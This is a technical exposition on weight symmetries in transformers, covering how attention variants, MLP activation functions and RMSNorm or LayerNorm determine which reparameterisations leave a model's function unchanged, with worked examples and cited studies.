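Some forbidden changes are hard to detect in short texts. Gao and colleagues show that a block mixing planes j and k violates the commutation condition at position p by 2|sin((θ_j − θ_k)p/2)| times the size of the block. For the two slowest planes of a head of width 128, the violation is less than 2% of the block's size at position 1,000. The error grows with distance, so the mixing is not a gauge freedom, but it could look like one in a test on short inputs.

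### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key head and one value head. Changing the shared W_K to W_K A^−T requires every query head in the group to use the same A, and changing the shared W_V to W_V B requires every W_O in the group to become B⁻¹W_O. Each group therefore has one A and one B, however many query heads it contains. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) states the same reduction for rotations of queries and keys.

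Sharing keys and using RoPE reduce the freedom independently. When a layer does both, its query-key freedom has g·d_h dimensions, where g is the number of key heads and d_h is the width of each head. The table gives the counts for one layer with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, which has 64 query heads and 8 key heads, all of width 128.

| | Without RoPE | With RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| A key head for every query head | 1,048,576 | 8,192 |
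| 8 shared key heads | 131,072 | 1,024 |

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* gives the formula g·d_h, but its worked figure for this model, 131,072, leaves out the effect of RoPE. The value-output freedom does have 131,072 dimensions, because RoPE doesn't affect it.

Sharing keys makes some comparisons between query heads meaningful. A gauge transformation multiplies plane k of every query head in a group by the same complex number, so the ratio of two heads' sizes in that plane and the difference of their phases are invariant. Neither is invariant between heads in different groups.

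Gao and colleagues encountered these arbitrary phases when compressing the stored keys of Mistral-7B, a model with 8 key heads per layer. Their method combines coordinates of the same frequency from different key heads, and only complex coefficients can correct for the heads' different phases. With two combined directions per frequency, the complex version scored between 78.00 and 84.75 on four tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. The real version used the same amount of storage but produced repetitive text and scored zero in all three runs. The complex version also has more coefficients to fit, so arbitrary phases may not explain the whole gap.

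### Rotating only some coordinates

Some models rotate only r of a head's d_h coordinates. The others behave like planes with an angle of zero, whose cosine is 1. By the earlier argument, A still cannot mix them with the rotating planes, but the argument does not restrict how A mixes them with each other. Gao and colleagues note more generally that coinciding frequencies enlarge the set of commuting matrices.

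The matrix A then consists of r/2 complex numbers and one arbitrary invertible matrix of width d_h − r, for a total of r + (d_h − r)² dimensions. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* includes models that rotate 16 of 64 coordinates. Their heads have 16 + 48² = 2,320 free query-key dimensions, compared with 64 under full rotation and 4,096 under none. The invariants are eight complex matrices C_k and one ordinary QK matrix built from the other 48 coordinates. Any key bias on those 48 coordinates is redundant again.

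### Normalised queries and keys

Many recent models normalise queries and keys before rotating them. In the RMSNorm version that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) defines, the model applies RMSNorm separately to each head's query and key. Queries have one set of gains and keys another, and all heads in the layer commonly share both sets. With q = x_m W_Q and k = x_n W_K, the score is proportional to

q Γ_q R_t Γ_k k^T / (|q| |k|)

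where Γ_q and Γ_k are diagonal matrices of gains. This leaves out a small constant ε that the model adds to the mean square of the coordinates to avoid dividing by zero.

The lengths in the denominator rule out most choices of A. Replacing q by qA changes |q| by a factor that generally depends on the direction of q, and the numerator, which is linear in q, cannot compensate. A must therefore be a rotation or reflection times a number s. Because s cancels within the normalised query, the key needs no opposite change. Each query head and each key head therefore has its own free scale, even when query heads share keys.

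The rotation must also pass through the gains and R_t, so it can only turn individual planes whose two coordinates have gains of equal size in both Γ_q and Γ_k. Nothing in training keeps these gains equal, so a trained model usually has no such rotation. The gains add a small freedom of their own, with d_h/2 dimensions for the whole layer, because one can multiply both query gains of a plane by a number and divide both key gains by it.

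The scales are completely free only if ε is zero. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves a parallel result for the size of the token vector, which affects the query in the same way as the scale of W_Q. If ε is zero, the size of the token vector has no effect on the score. Otherwise, once the query is large enough, the score's sensitivity to that size falls in inverse proportion to its cube.

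Normalisation also makes the cosine between two of a head's queries invariant, when measured before the gains are applied, because rotations and a common scale both preserve it.

### Compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek-V2 and V3, stores a compressed vector for each token in place of full keys and values. As *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) defines it, the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W_D and applies RMSNorm to get a latent vector of width d_c. Each head expands this vector into its own unrotated key and value. A separate rotary key of width d_r, which all heads share, encodes the token's position. Each head's attention score is the sum of two dot products, one with the unrotated key and one with the rotary key.

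The reason for the split is the same obstacle that limits A. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can avoid rebuilding full keys by merging each head's key expansion into its query matrix. If the expanded keys were rotated, R_t would stand between the two matrices, and the merged matrix would have to be different for every t. Leaving these keys unrotated solves the problem and restores the general freedom. The layer's definition gives the following changes:

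- Each head has an arbitrary invertible matrix between its unrotated queries and keys, and another between its values and outputs.
- Each plane of the shared rotary key has one complex number for the whole layer, which gives d_r dimensions.
- Any rotation of the latent vector preserves its length, so it passes through the RMSNorm, and the heads' expansion matrices can undo it. They can also absorb changes to the norm's gains. Together these give d_c(d_c + 1)/2 dimensions.

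*A Training-Memory Regression in MLA Sequence Parallelism* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3's sizes as 128 heads, unrotated keys and values of width 128, a rotary key of width 64 and a latent vector of width 512. In each layer, the matrices inside the heads contribute 2 × 128 × 128² = 4,194,304 dimensions of freedom, the latent vector 131,328 and the rotary key 64. DeepSeek's models also compress their queries, as *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) describes, and a normalised query latent has the same kind of freedom as the key-value latent. These counts are lower limits because there may be freedoms that weren't derived from the definition.

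Merging the key expansion into the query matrix is not itself a gauge transformation, because the merged weights no longer fit the original architecture. *TransMLA* (2025) observes that the merged layer acts like one with a single shared key head as wide as the latent vector. In DeepSeek-V3, the unrotated part of each query would grow from 128 to 512 coordinates.

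## MLP layers: how the activation function decides what is free

An MLP layer applies its activation function between W_up and W_down, so a matrix inserted before that function and its inverse inserted after it do not generally cancel. Let σ be an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, and b the bias. The ungated layer computes

σ(x W_up + b) W_down

Replacing W_up by W_up A and b by bA changes the vector that enters the activation function from z to zA. The next matrix can absorb this change if some invertible matrix B satisfies

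σ(zA) = σ(z)B for every z

because replacing W_down by B⁻¹W_down then restores the output. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, called the set of all such invertible matrices A the intertwiner group of the activation function.

### Computing the group

Setting z to each standard basis vector in turn gives σ(A) = σ(I)B, where σ acts on every entry of the matrix. If σ(I) is invertible, A determines B. For functions with σ(0) = 0 and σ(1) = 1, such as ReLU, B = σ(A).

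To find the possible matrices A, suppose that σ is not a straight line and has a derivative except at finitely many points. Coordinate j of zA is y_j = Σ_i z_i A_ij. Differentiating coordinate j of the condition with respect to z_i gives

σ′(y_j) A_ij = σ′(z_i) B_ij

If A_ij is not zero and we hold z_i at a value where σ′(z_i) is not zero, the right-hand side is constant, so σ′(y_j) cannot change when the other coordinates of z vary. If column j of A had a second nonzero entry A_kj, varying z_k would move y_j along the whole number line. The slope σ′ would then be the same everywhere, making σ a straight line, which it is not. Each column of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, so A reorders the neurons and multiplies each by its own number.

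This argument, which Godfrey and colleagues prove in full, reduces the problem to a single neuron. The remaining task is to find the numbers λ and μ for which σ(λz) = μσ(z) at every z:

- ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and keeps positive ones. Any positive λ works, with μ = λ. A negative λ fails because it makes the neuron active on the wrong side of zero. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope, has the same solutions.
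- For the sigmoid, z = 0 gives μ = 1. The function is strictly increasing, so λ = 1.
- GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing by z gives λΦ(λz) = μΦ(z), and letting z approach zero gives λ = μ. Then Φ(λz) = Φ(z), so λ = 1. The same steps work for SiLU, which is z times the sigmoid of z.
- For a power z^p, any nonzero λ works, with μ = λ^p.

The reduction depends on σ acting on each coordinate separately. Zhao and colleagues describe "radial" activations, which multiply a whole vector by a function of its length. With these, every orthogonal transformation in O(d_ff) remains a symmetry.

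Gated layers have two input branches, so they don't fit the definition directly, but we can still look for changes that cancel within each neuron. In the table, w is a neuron's input vector (its column of W_up, written as a row) and v is its output vector (its row of W_down). For gated layers, g is the gate vector and u is the up vector. A bias counts as one more entry of the input vector. The neurons in every layer can also be reordered.

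| Layer | Group, apart from reordering | Invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GL(d_ff) | the product W_up W_down |
| ReLU | w by c, v by 1/c, for c > 0 | w^T v and the direction of w |
| Leaky ReLU | same as ReLU | same as ReLU |
| Sigmoid | none | w and v |
| GELU | none | w and v |
| Power z^p, p ≥ 2 | w by c, v by c^−p, for c ≠ 0 | the tensor product of p copies of w with v |
| SwiGLU | u by c, v by 1/c, for c ≠ 0 | g and u^T v |
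| Bilinear | g by a, u by c, v by 1/(ac), for a, c ≠ 0; swapping g and u | a third-order tensor, symmetrised over the two inputs |

The intertwiner group can exclude discrete function-preserving changes that use the output bias. For example, the sigmoid of −z is one minus the sigmoid of z, so the function stays the same if we flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's w, b and v and add the old v to the output bias.

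### ReLU neurons

In the next table, we take a single neuron in a stream of width 2, scale its input vector and bias by c, and divide its output vector by c.

| | Original | c = 2 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (1, −2) | (2, −4) | (−1, 2) |
| b | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| v | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (−4, −2) |
| w^T v | [4 2; −8 −4] | [4 2; −8 −4] | [4 2; −8 −4] |
| ReLU output at x = (3, 1) | (8, 4) | (8, 4) | (0, 0) |
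| GELU output at x = (3, 1) | (7.82, 3.91) | (8.00, 4.00) | (0.18, 0.09) |
| GELU output at x = (0, 1) | (−0.63, −0.32) | (−0.09, −0.05) | (−3.37, −1.68) |

Doubling the input weights w and halving the output weights v leaves the ReLU neuron's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this the positive-scaling symmetry. The individual lengths of w and v are arbitrary, so ranking ReLU neurons by either one gives no information about the function. The product of the two lengths is invariant, and is 10 in each of the first two columns.

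The outer product w^T v is a d by d matrix that describes what the neuron does when it is active, since its output is then x w^T v + bv. The neuron in the last column has the same outer product but computes a different function, because it is active on the opposite side of its threshold. A complete description therefore also needs the direction of w and the offset b/|w|, which locate the boundary between active and inactive inputs.

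As long as the set of active neurons doesn't change, the layer's output is linear in these outer products and the vectors bv. Stock and Gribonval (2021) constructed a description of ReLU networks of any depth in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*. Their description is also invariant to scaling, and the network's output is locally linear in it.

### GELU neurons

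With GELU, the same rescaling changes the function. At x = (0, 1) in the table, doubling the input weights and halving the output weights shrinks the output by a factor of seven. |w| sets how sharply the neuron bends near its threshold, so the function depends on |w| and |v| separately.

The intertwiner calculation leaves open whether several neurons could change together and compensate for one another, but GELU's second derivative rules this out for almost all weights. This derivative is (2 − z²) times the normal density, so each neuron contributes a bump whose position and width depend on its w and b. Bumps with different positions or widths are linearly independent. Therefore, if no two neurons share the same bump and the layer can receive any input, the layer's function determines each neuron's v, and its w and b up to a common sign. Flipping that sign changes the neuron's output by a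 linear function of x, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. The linear terms from several flips can cancel only for special weights.

In a typical GELU layer, only the order of the neurons is arbitrary. The bias and the lengths of w and v are meaningful as they stand, but the individual entries of w and v still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which can be rotated.

A GELU neuron has almost the same scaling freedom as a ReLU neuron if its inputs to the activation function are nearly always far from zero. GELU and ReLU then give almost the same values, so the split of scale between w and v barely affects the output. The approximation is poor for inputs from a standard normal distribution. Godfrey and colleagues found that the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) approaches 0.127λ for large λ, which is about a fifth of the typical size of λGELU(z).

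### SwiGLU neurons

Most current language models use SwiGLU, the gated layer with SiLU as its activation function. Each neuron adds

SiLU(x g^T) (x u^T) v

to the stream. The up vector u enters linearly, so multiplying it by c and dividing v by c changes nothing. The gate vector g passes through SiLU, which allows no rescaling. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write this freedom for a whole layer as W_up → W_up S and W_down → S⁻¹W_down, where S is any invertible diagonal matrix. It has d_ff dimensions, as many as in a ReLU layer of the same width.

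Unlike the scale of a ReLU neuron, c can be negative. A common way to interpret a neuron is to multiply v by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose scores the neuron raises most. Setting c = −1 swaps this list with the list of tokens whose scores the neuron lowers most. The neuron's activation also changes sign, so the texts with the highest activations become those with the lowest. Anyone interpreting a SwiGLU neuron therefore has to look at both ends of its range or interpret the signs of u and v together.

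Neurons with the same gate vector have a larger freedom because only the sum of their outer products u^T v affects the output. Similarly, only the sum of the OV matrices matters for heads that share a QK matrix. When the gate vectors or QK matrices are nearly equal, the separate roles of the neurons or heads become hard to distinguish.

Which freedoms remain depends on where the activation function is applied. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) considers a variant that applies it to the product (x g^T)(x u^T). In that variant, swapping g and u leaves the output unchanged, as does multiplying one by a nonzero constant and dividing the other by it. Applying the activation function only to the gate removes the freedom to swap, except in degenerate cases or when the function is linear. With SiLU, it also removes the freedom to rescale g and u against each other.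 With ReLU, that rescaling still works for positive constants, so each neuron has two free scales instead of the one it has with SiLU.

The up-down freedom affects measurements and is exact in practice. Kim proved that rescaling SwiGLU neurons can produce any ranking of them by gradient size, provided their gradients are nonzero. In a separate study, Kim found that training is also sensitive to how scale is split between the two matrices. Scaling by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so it can avoid rounding error. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) searched over such scalings, along with reorderings and changes to the attention weights, to make the file of a 135-million-parameter model compress better. This saved 14,416 bytes, with zero error in the sampled outputs.

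### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without an activation function. Each neuron adds (x g^T)(x u^T)v to the layer's output. This term stays the same if g, u and v are scaled by factors whose product is 1, or if g and u are swapped. The scaling gives each neuron two continuous free dimensions.

Swapping is the reason that the invariant has to be symmetrised. A neuron with g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂. The matrix g^T u is [0 1; 0 0] before a swap and [0 0; 1 0] after it, but the average of g^T u and u^T g is [0 ½; ½ 0] in both cases. Call this average S_j for neuron j. The invariant of the whole layer is the d by d by d tensor

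T = Σ_j S_j ⊗ v_j

In a bilinear layer's tensor T, the entry T_abk gives the contribution of the product x_a x_b to output k, where a and b are input coordinates and k is an output coordinate. The tensor lists the coefficients of the layer's quadratic polynomials, so two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their tensors are equal.

Whether the tensor also determines the individual neurons is a separate question. For a single neuron it does, up to scaling and swapping, because a product of two linear functions has only one factorisation. Two neurons with the same output vector can fail:

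x₁²v − x₂²v = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)v

The left side uses two neurons and the right side uses one, which leaves the other neuron free to do nothing.

The decomposition is unique if the 2d_ff vectors g_j and u_j are linearly independent and no two output vectors are parallel. To see why, choose a direction y in the output and combine the tensor's slices into the matrix

M(y) = Σ_j (v_j · y) S_j

Repeating this for a second direction y′ gives a second matrix, M(y′). In suitable coordinates, both matrices are block diagonal with one 2 by 2 block per neuron, and each block of M(y) is (v_j · y)/(v_j · y′) times the matching block of M(y′). For almost every choice of y and y′, these ratios are all different. They are the generalised eigenvalues of the pair, so computing them separates the neurons.

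This condition requires d_ff to be at most d/2, but MLPs are usually wider than the residual stream. For wider layers, counting parameters gives an upper limit on the width at which the decomposition can be unique. Each neuron has 3d weights and two free rescalings, so it contributes 3d − 2 parameters, while the symmetrised tensor has d²(d + 1)/2 independent entries. If d_ff(3d − 2) exceeds this number, there are continuous families of decompositions. For d = 768, this happens above about 98,500 neurons, far more than the 3,072 of a typical layer. Counting therefore does not rule out a unique decomposition at normal widths, but it does not prove that one exists.

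Researchers can also analyze the tensor without recovering the neurons. The output along y is x M(y) x^T, where M(y) is symmetric and so has perpendicular eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are distinct, these eigenvectors are unique up to sign, even when different sets of neurons give the same tensor. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) used eigenvectors to split bilinear MLPs into features with sparse interactions, and found the features qualitatively easier to interpret after training with weight decay and noise. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) decomposed the weights of models trained on various tasks without using inputs, and found low-rank structure in the layers. It proposes replacing ordinary MLPs with bilinear layers. The method does not carry over exactly to existing SwiGLU models, because a layer with SiLU on the gate isn't quadratic.

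### When scaling and reordering are not the whole story

For ReLU networks with several layers, scaling and reordering are the only weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged at every weight setting. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved this in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two neurons or channels in every hidden layer. Their theorem covers both linear and non-linear changes, provided they are quasianalytic, a smoothness condition under which the Taylor series at one point determines the whole map.

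Particular weight settings can still have extra freedom. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which this happens:

- A neuron in a later layer is never active. For example, all its weights and its bias may be negative, while its inputs have already passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative. Small changes to its weights then have no effect.
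- Two neurons in adjacent layers are never active together, so the weight between them doesn't matter.
- A later ReLU sets to zero everything that distinguished some of the earlier layers' outputs.
- All the inputs that activate a neuron lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so its weights can change in ways that have no effect on that subspace.

A neuron with negative weights and a negative bias stays inactive after any sufficiently small change to those parameters, so such settings fill a region of positive volume, unlike the rare settings where a matrix loses rank.

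Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are in random networks. For each network, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many inputs. The rank of these gradients is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. Reaching the maximum rank indicates that a network has no hidden symmetry. The table shows the share of 5,000 random networks that reached it.

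| Layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The input dimension equals the width in these networks. With the input dimension fixed at 5 instead, the share fell slightly as the hidden layers became wider. The percentages are lower bounds because a finite set of inputs can miss some directions. They also come from very small, untrained networks, so they give little evidence about the frequency in large trained ones.

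In many architectures, networks without hidden symmetries also fill a region of positive volume in weight space. Grigsby and colleagues proved this for architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) likewise finds open sets of weights that the function determines up to positive scaling and reordering of neurons. In such an architecture, whether a network's weights are identifiable depends on their values.

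A transformer's MLP has only one hidden layer, but the limits on its input can create the same problem. Without learned gains, RMSNorm produces vectors of length at most √d, so |x w^T| cannot exceed √d|w|. A ReLU neuron with a bias below −√d|w| never activates, so its output vector can take any value. If the bias is above √d|w|, the neuron is always active and acts as a linear map. Only the sum of the outer products of such neurons matters. For networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the weights from a bounded set of inputs. GELU and SiLU neurons are never exactly inactive over a range of inputs, although their outputs can be too small for a computer to register.

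### Experiments with the ReLU group

Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether the ReLU group describes anything about trained networks. They used image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

Researchers tested whether later layers can undo transformations from the ReLU group. In a trained five-layer convolutional network, they transformed one layer's output before its activation function, using either a random member of the group or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. The "rotation penalty", the accuracy that the network failed to recover, was much smaller for members of the ReLU group. The theory predicts this because the next layer can exactly undo those transformations but not a general rotation.

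Another experiment "stitched" together networks trained from different random weights, joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer and training only that layer. When the connecting layer could be any linear map, the stitched network nearly matched the originals' accuracy of about 91%. It came within ten percentage points at all but one of the tested layers when the connecting layer could only rescale and reorder neurons. Low-rank linear maps did worse, even though they have more parameters. The ReLU group therefore accounts for much of the difference between independently trained networks, but the remaining gap shows that their neurons are not just rescaled and reordered copies of each other.

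Stitching with the ReLU group worked poorly when Godfrey and colleagues joined vision transformers after whole blocks. They expected this because a transformer block does not end in an activation function, so nothing limits the freedom in its output to scaling and reordering.

In their last experiment, Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the activation function makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Scaling and reordering map the coordinate axes onto one another, so ReLU singles out those axes in a way that a linear layer does not. The researchers used network dissection, which counts how many neurons match a predefined visual concept, and repeated the count after gradually rotating the layer's coordinates. Bau and colleagues had found in 2017 that rotation reduces this count.

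In a standard ResNet-50 image classifier, the number of matching neurons fell as before. It did not fall in a modified ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there. This supports the idea that interpretable neurons depend on the activation function and not on coordinates in general. However, the two models without that activation function had far fewer matching neurons in any coordinates, so their counts had less room to fall. Three vision models are also weak evidence about language models.

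Later work applied the approach to weights instead of activations. Li and Shen apply MLP reorderings and SwiGLU scalings, among other changes, to two separately trained transformers so that averaging their weights gives a working model. For language models with 160 million parameters, the loss barely rises along the straight line between the two transformed models. Deng and colleagues present their theorem on non-linear changes as a complement to the intertwiner group.

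## The residual stream: rotations under RMSNorm and LayerNorm

The residual stream's gauge freedom involves every layer at once because all layers share its coordinates, whereas the freedoms of heads and neurons each act inside one layer. The type of normalisation determines how large the residual stream's freedom is.

### Why the stream can rotate

Without its learned gains, but with the small constant ε included, RMSNorm is the function

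norm(x) = x / √(|x|²/d + ε)

Let Q be any matrix in O(d), so that QQ^T = I. Then |xQ|² = xQQ^T x^T = |x|². The denominator is the same for xQ as for x, so

norm(xQ) = norm(x)Q

Now multiply every writing matrix on the right by Q and every reading matrix on the left by its inverse, Q^T:

W_E → W_E Q, W_O → W_O Q, W_down → W_down Q

W → Q^T W for W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_up, W_gate and W_U

Output biases and learned position vectors enter the stream, so they become bQ and pQ. The biases of queries, keys, values and neurons stay as they are. We can follow one token through the changed model:

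1. The embedding gives xQ where it used to give x.
2. The normalisation turns this into norm(x)Q.
3. A reading matrix produces norm(x)QQ^T W = norm(x)W, so the layer's queries, keys, values and neuron activations are the same as before.
4. If z is the layer's internal result, its writing matrix now adds zWQ to the stream.
5. The new stream is xQ + zWQ = (x + zW)Q, which is the old one multiplied by Q.

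The same steps apply to every later layer, and the unembedding cancels the last Q. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this theorem and named the property computational invariance. *GLF-Q* (2026) gives the matching rules for a vision transformer. All layers must share one Q because the skip connection in step 5 adds a layer's output to the existing stream, and the sum only makes sense if both are in the same coordinates.

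No larger group of matrices works. Suppose we multiply the stream by an invertible matrix G. The reading matrices can compensate only if the new normalised vector is a fixed linear function of the old one, norm(xG) = norm(x)H. Then xG is a multiple of xH for every x, so every vector is an eigenvector of GH⁻¹. Only multiples of the identity have that property, so G = cH for some number c. Substituting this back, we find that G multiplies the root mean square of every vector by c. If ε is zero, G is therefore a rotation or reflection times a number. If ε is positive, letting x approach zero gives c = 1, so G must be in O(d). The argument assumes that the stream can take any value and that each layer reads all of its directions.

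### How unequal gains hide the freedom

Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of an RMSNorm's learned gains. Rotations pass through the division but generally not through Γ.

For example, let d = 2, ε = 0 and x = (1, 1), which normalisation leaves unchanged. Let the gains be 2 and 1, let the reading matrix W be the identity, and let Q = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6], a rotation by about 53 degrees. Then xQ = (−0.2, 1.4).

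| | Vector after norm and gains | Reading matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | [1 0; 0 1] | (2, 1) |
| Rotated, reading matrix Q^T W | (−0.4, 1.4) | [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6] | (0.88, 1.16) |
| Gains folded, then rotated | (−0.2, 1.4) | [1.2 −0.8; 1.6 0.6] | (2, 1) |
| Gains kept, reading matrix adjusted | (−0.4, 1.4) | [0.6 −0.4; 1.6 0.6] | (2, 1) |

The rule Q^T W fails in the second row because, after the rotation, the gains stretch different directions. Folding fixes this by replacing each reading matrix W with ΓW and setting the gains to 1, after which the rotation gives Q^T ΓW. The last row keeps the gains unchanged and gets the same result with the reading matrix Γ⁻¹Q^T ΓW. The rotation freedom therefore remains when the gains are unequal, provided that no gain is zero.

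Folding is itself a gauge transformation, since an RMSNorm whose gains all equal 1 still fits the architecture. More generally, multiplying any gain by a nonzero number and dividing the matching row of every matrix that reads from that norm by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Each normalisation therefore adds d free dimensions.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asked which rotations work under the rule Q^T W when the gains stay explicit. Q^T ΓQ must then be diagonal for every norm in the model. If every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one norm, the only solutions are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. In five published models, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no pair that tied in every norm.

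Sweeney also tested random allowed transformations on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and the output scores changed by at most 1.28 × 10⁻⁴. As a control, flipping signs independently in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm does not allow it, changed them by 105.8. Signed permutations are the right group for tracking individual coordinates from one model to another, but the architecture allows more transformations than these, because the adjusted reading matrix in the last row of the table works for every Q.

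Some models also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. No matrix comes after this norm's gains, so they cannot be folded into one. The layer's writing matrix can absorb a rotation before the norm, but the new gains Γ′ must still satisfy Γ′² = Q^T Γ²Q. If the gains all differ in size, Q must again be a signed permutation.

### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

Let **1** be the row vector of d ones. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is multiplication by the matrix M = I − **1**^T**1**/d. With β for the learned bias that LayerNorm adds at the end,

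LayerNorm(x) = norm(xM)Γ + β

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe M geometrically as removing the part of x that points along **1**. The later gains and bias cannot restore this part because they do not depend on it.

Ashkboos and colleagues used the formula to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm before rotating them:

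1. Multiply every writing matrix and output bias on the right by M. The stream now always has mean zero, and each LayerNorm gives the same result as before because MM = M.
2. Fold the gains into the reading matrices, as with RMSNorm.
3. Replace β by adding βW to the bias of each matrix W that reads from the norm.
4. Replace LayerNorm by RMSNorm, since there is no longer a mean to subtract.

The first step is a gauge transformation of the original model, but the last changes the architecture. The third can also require biases the original model doesn't have. The converted model has the full rotation freedom, including rotations that move the all-ones direction.

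In the LayerNorm model itself, a rotation must keep **1** fixed, up to a sign. Van Nierop identified these rotations as those of the remaining d − 1 dimensions. They form a group of dimension (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, which is 293,761 for GPT-2, where d = 768.

LayerNorm adds another freedom, which this count leaves out. One can add any multiple of **1** to any row of a writing matrix, because the next normalisation removes it. Similarly, adding the same number to every entry in a column of a folded reading matrix has no effect, because the coordinates of norm(xM) sum to zero.

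In a LayerNorm model, adding a constant to every coordinate of a neuron's writing vector can change its cosine similarity with other writing vectors without changing the function the model computes. For example, suppose two neurons write the vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), which are perpendicular. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 9, 10) and (11, 11, 8), whose cosine similarity is 0.987. Comparing writing vectors in such a model therefore requires first subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates.

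Adding a vector with nonzero mean to the residual stream affects a converted model differently from the original. The original model's LayerNorm removes the vector's component along **1**, but the converted model's RMSNorm does not. Subtracting the vector's mean before adding it avoids this difference.

Nothing in RMSNorm treats the all-ones direction, **1**, differently from any other. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, two of them with RMSNorm. In all seven, the stream vectors were on average perpendicular to **1**. They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant in practice. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence about training than it may seem, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions is usually within two degrees of perpendicular to any fixed direction.

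### The overall scale

Multiplying every writing matrix and output bias by a positive number s multiplies the whole stream by s. If ε is zero, normalisation removes this factor and the reading matrices need no change. The stream's overall scale is then arbitrary, which adds one dimension to the gauge freedom.

With a positive ε, rescaling the stream changes the function slightly. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and a token vector with a mean square of 1, doubling the stream lengthens the normalised vector by about four parts in a million. If the mean square equals ε, the increase is 26%. The scale is therefore only approximately free, and the error is largest where the stream is small. Multiplying ε by s² would make the invariance exact, but ε is a fixed setting of the architecture, not a weight.

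Gupta and colleagues found that the average length of stream vectors increases with depth. The overall scale s multiplies the stream by the same factor at every layer, so it doesn't change the ratio between the lengths at two layers.

### Tied embeddings

Some models tie the embedding and unembedding by setting W_U = W_E^T. A rotation by itself preserves this tie, because Q^T W_E^T is the transpose of W_E Q. Folding the gains of the final normalisation into the unembedding turns it into ΓW_E^T, which is no longer the transpose of W_E, so the folded model has to store two matrices.

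If the embedding and unembedding must stay tied, the final gains restrict which rotations are allowed. The rotated model computes its scores as norm(x)QΓ′Q^T W_E^T. When W_E has rank d, these match the original scores only if Γ′ = Q^T ΓQ. Both Γ and Γ′ are diagonal, so Q can mix only coordinates with equal final gains. If the final gains all differ, the coordinate axes of the stream are therefore fixed up to order and sign.

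How freely a tied model's residual stream can be rotated depends on whether weight tying counts as part of the architecture. Storing the embedding and unembedding matrices separately restores the full O(d) freedom without changing the function. An argument that a tied model has meaningful coordinates therefore depends on how the final layer shares its weights. Whether training also favours particular coordinates is an empirical question.

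### A separate rotation for each layer

A model could use different coordinates at each layer if its skip connections could convert between them. To change the stream's coordinates from Q₁ to Q₂ across a layer, the skip connection must multiply xQ₁ by Q₁^T Q₂, which gives xQ₂. The layer's output can be added to this once its writing matrix is multiplied on the right by Q₂.

Ordinary skip connections carry no matrix, so this is not a gauge freedom of a standard transformer. Van Nierop's construction adds a rotation matrix to each of the two skip connections in a block. Each matrix adds as many parameters as free choices of coordinates, so the number of parameters that affect the function stays the same. In this view, a standard transformer is the result of using the extra freedom to set every skip matrix to the identity.

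The width of the residual stream also depends partly on how the function is represented. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that Q can be rectangular. If Q has d rows and more than d columns, and QQ^T = I, it preserves lengths and moves the model into a wider stream. The wider model computes the same function once one adjusts constants in the norm, but it has a different architecture.

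### What the rotation leaves unchanged

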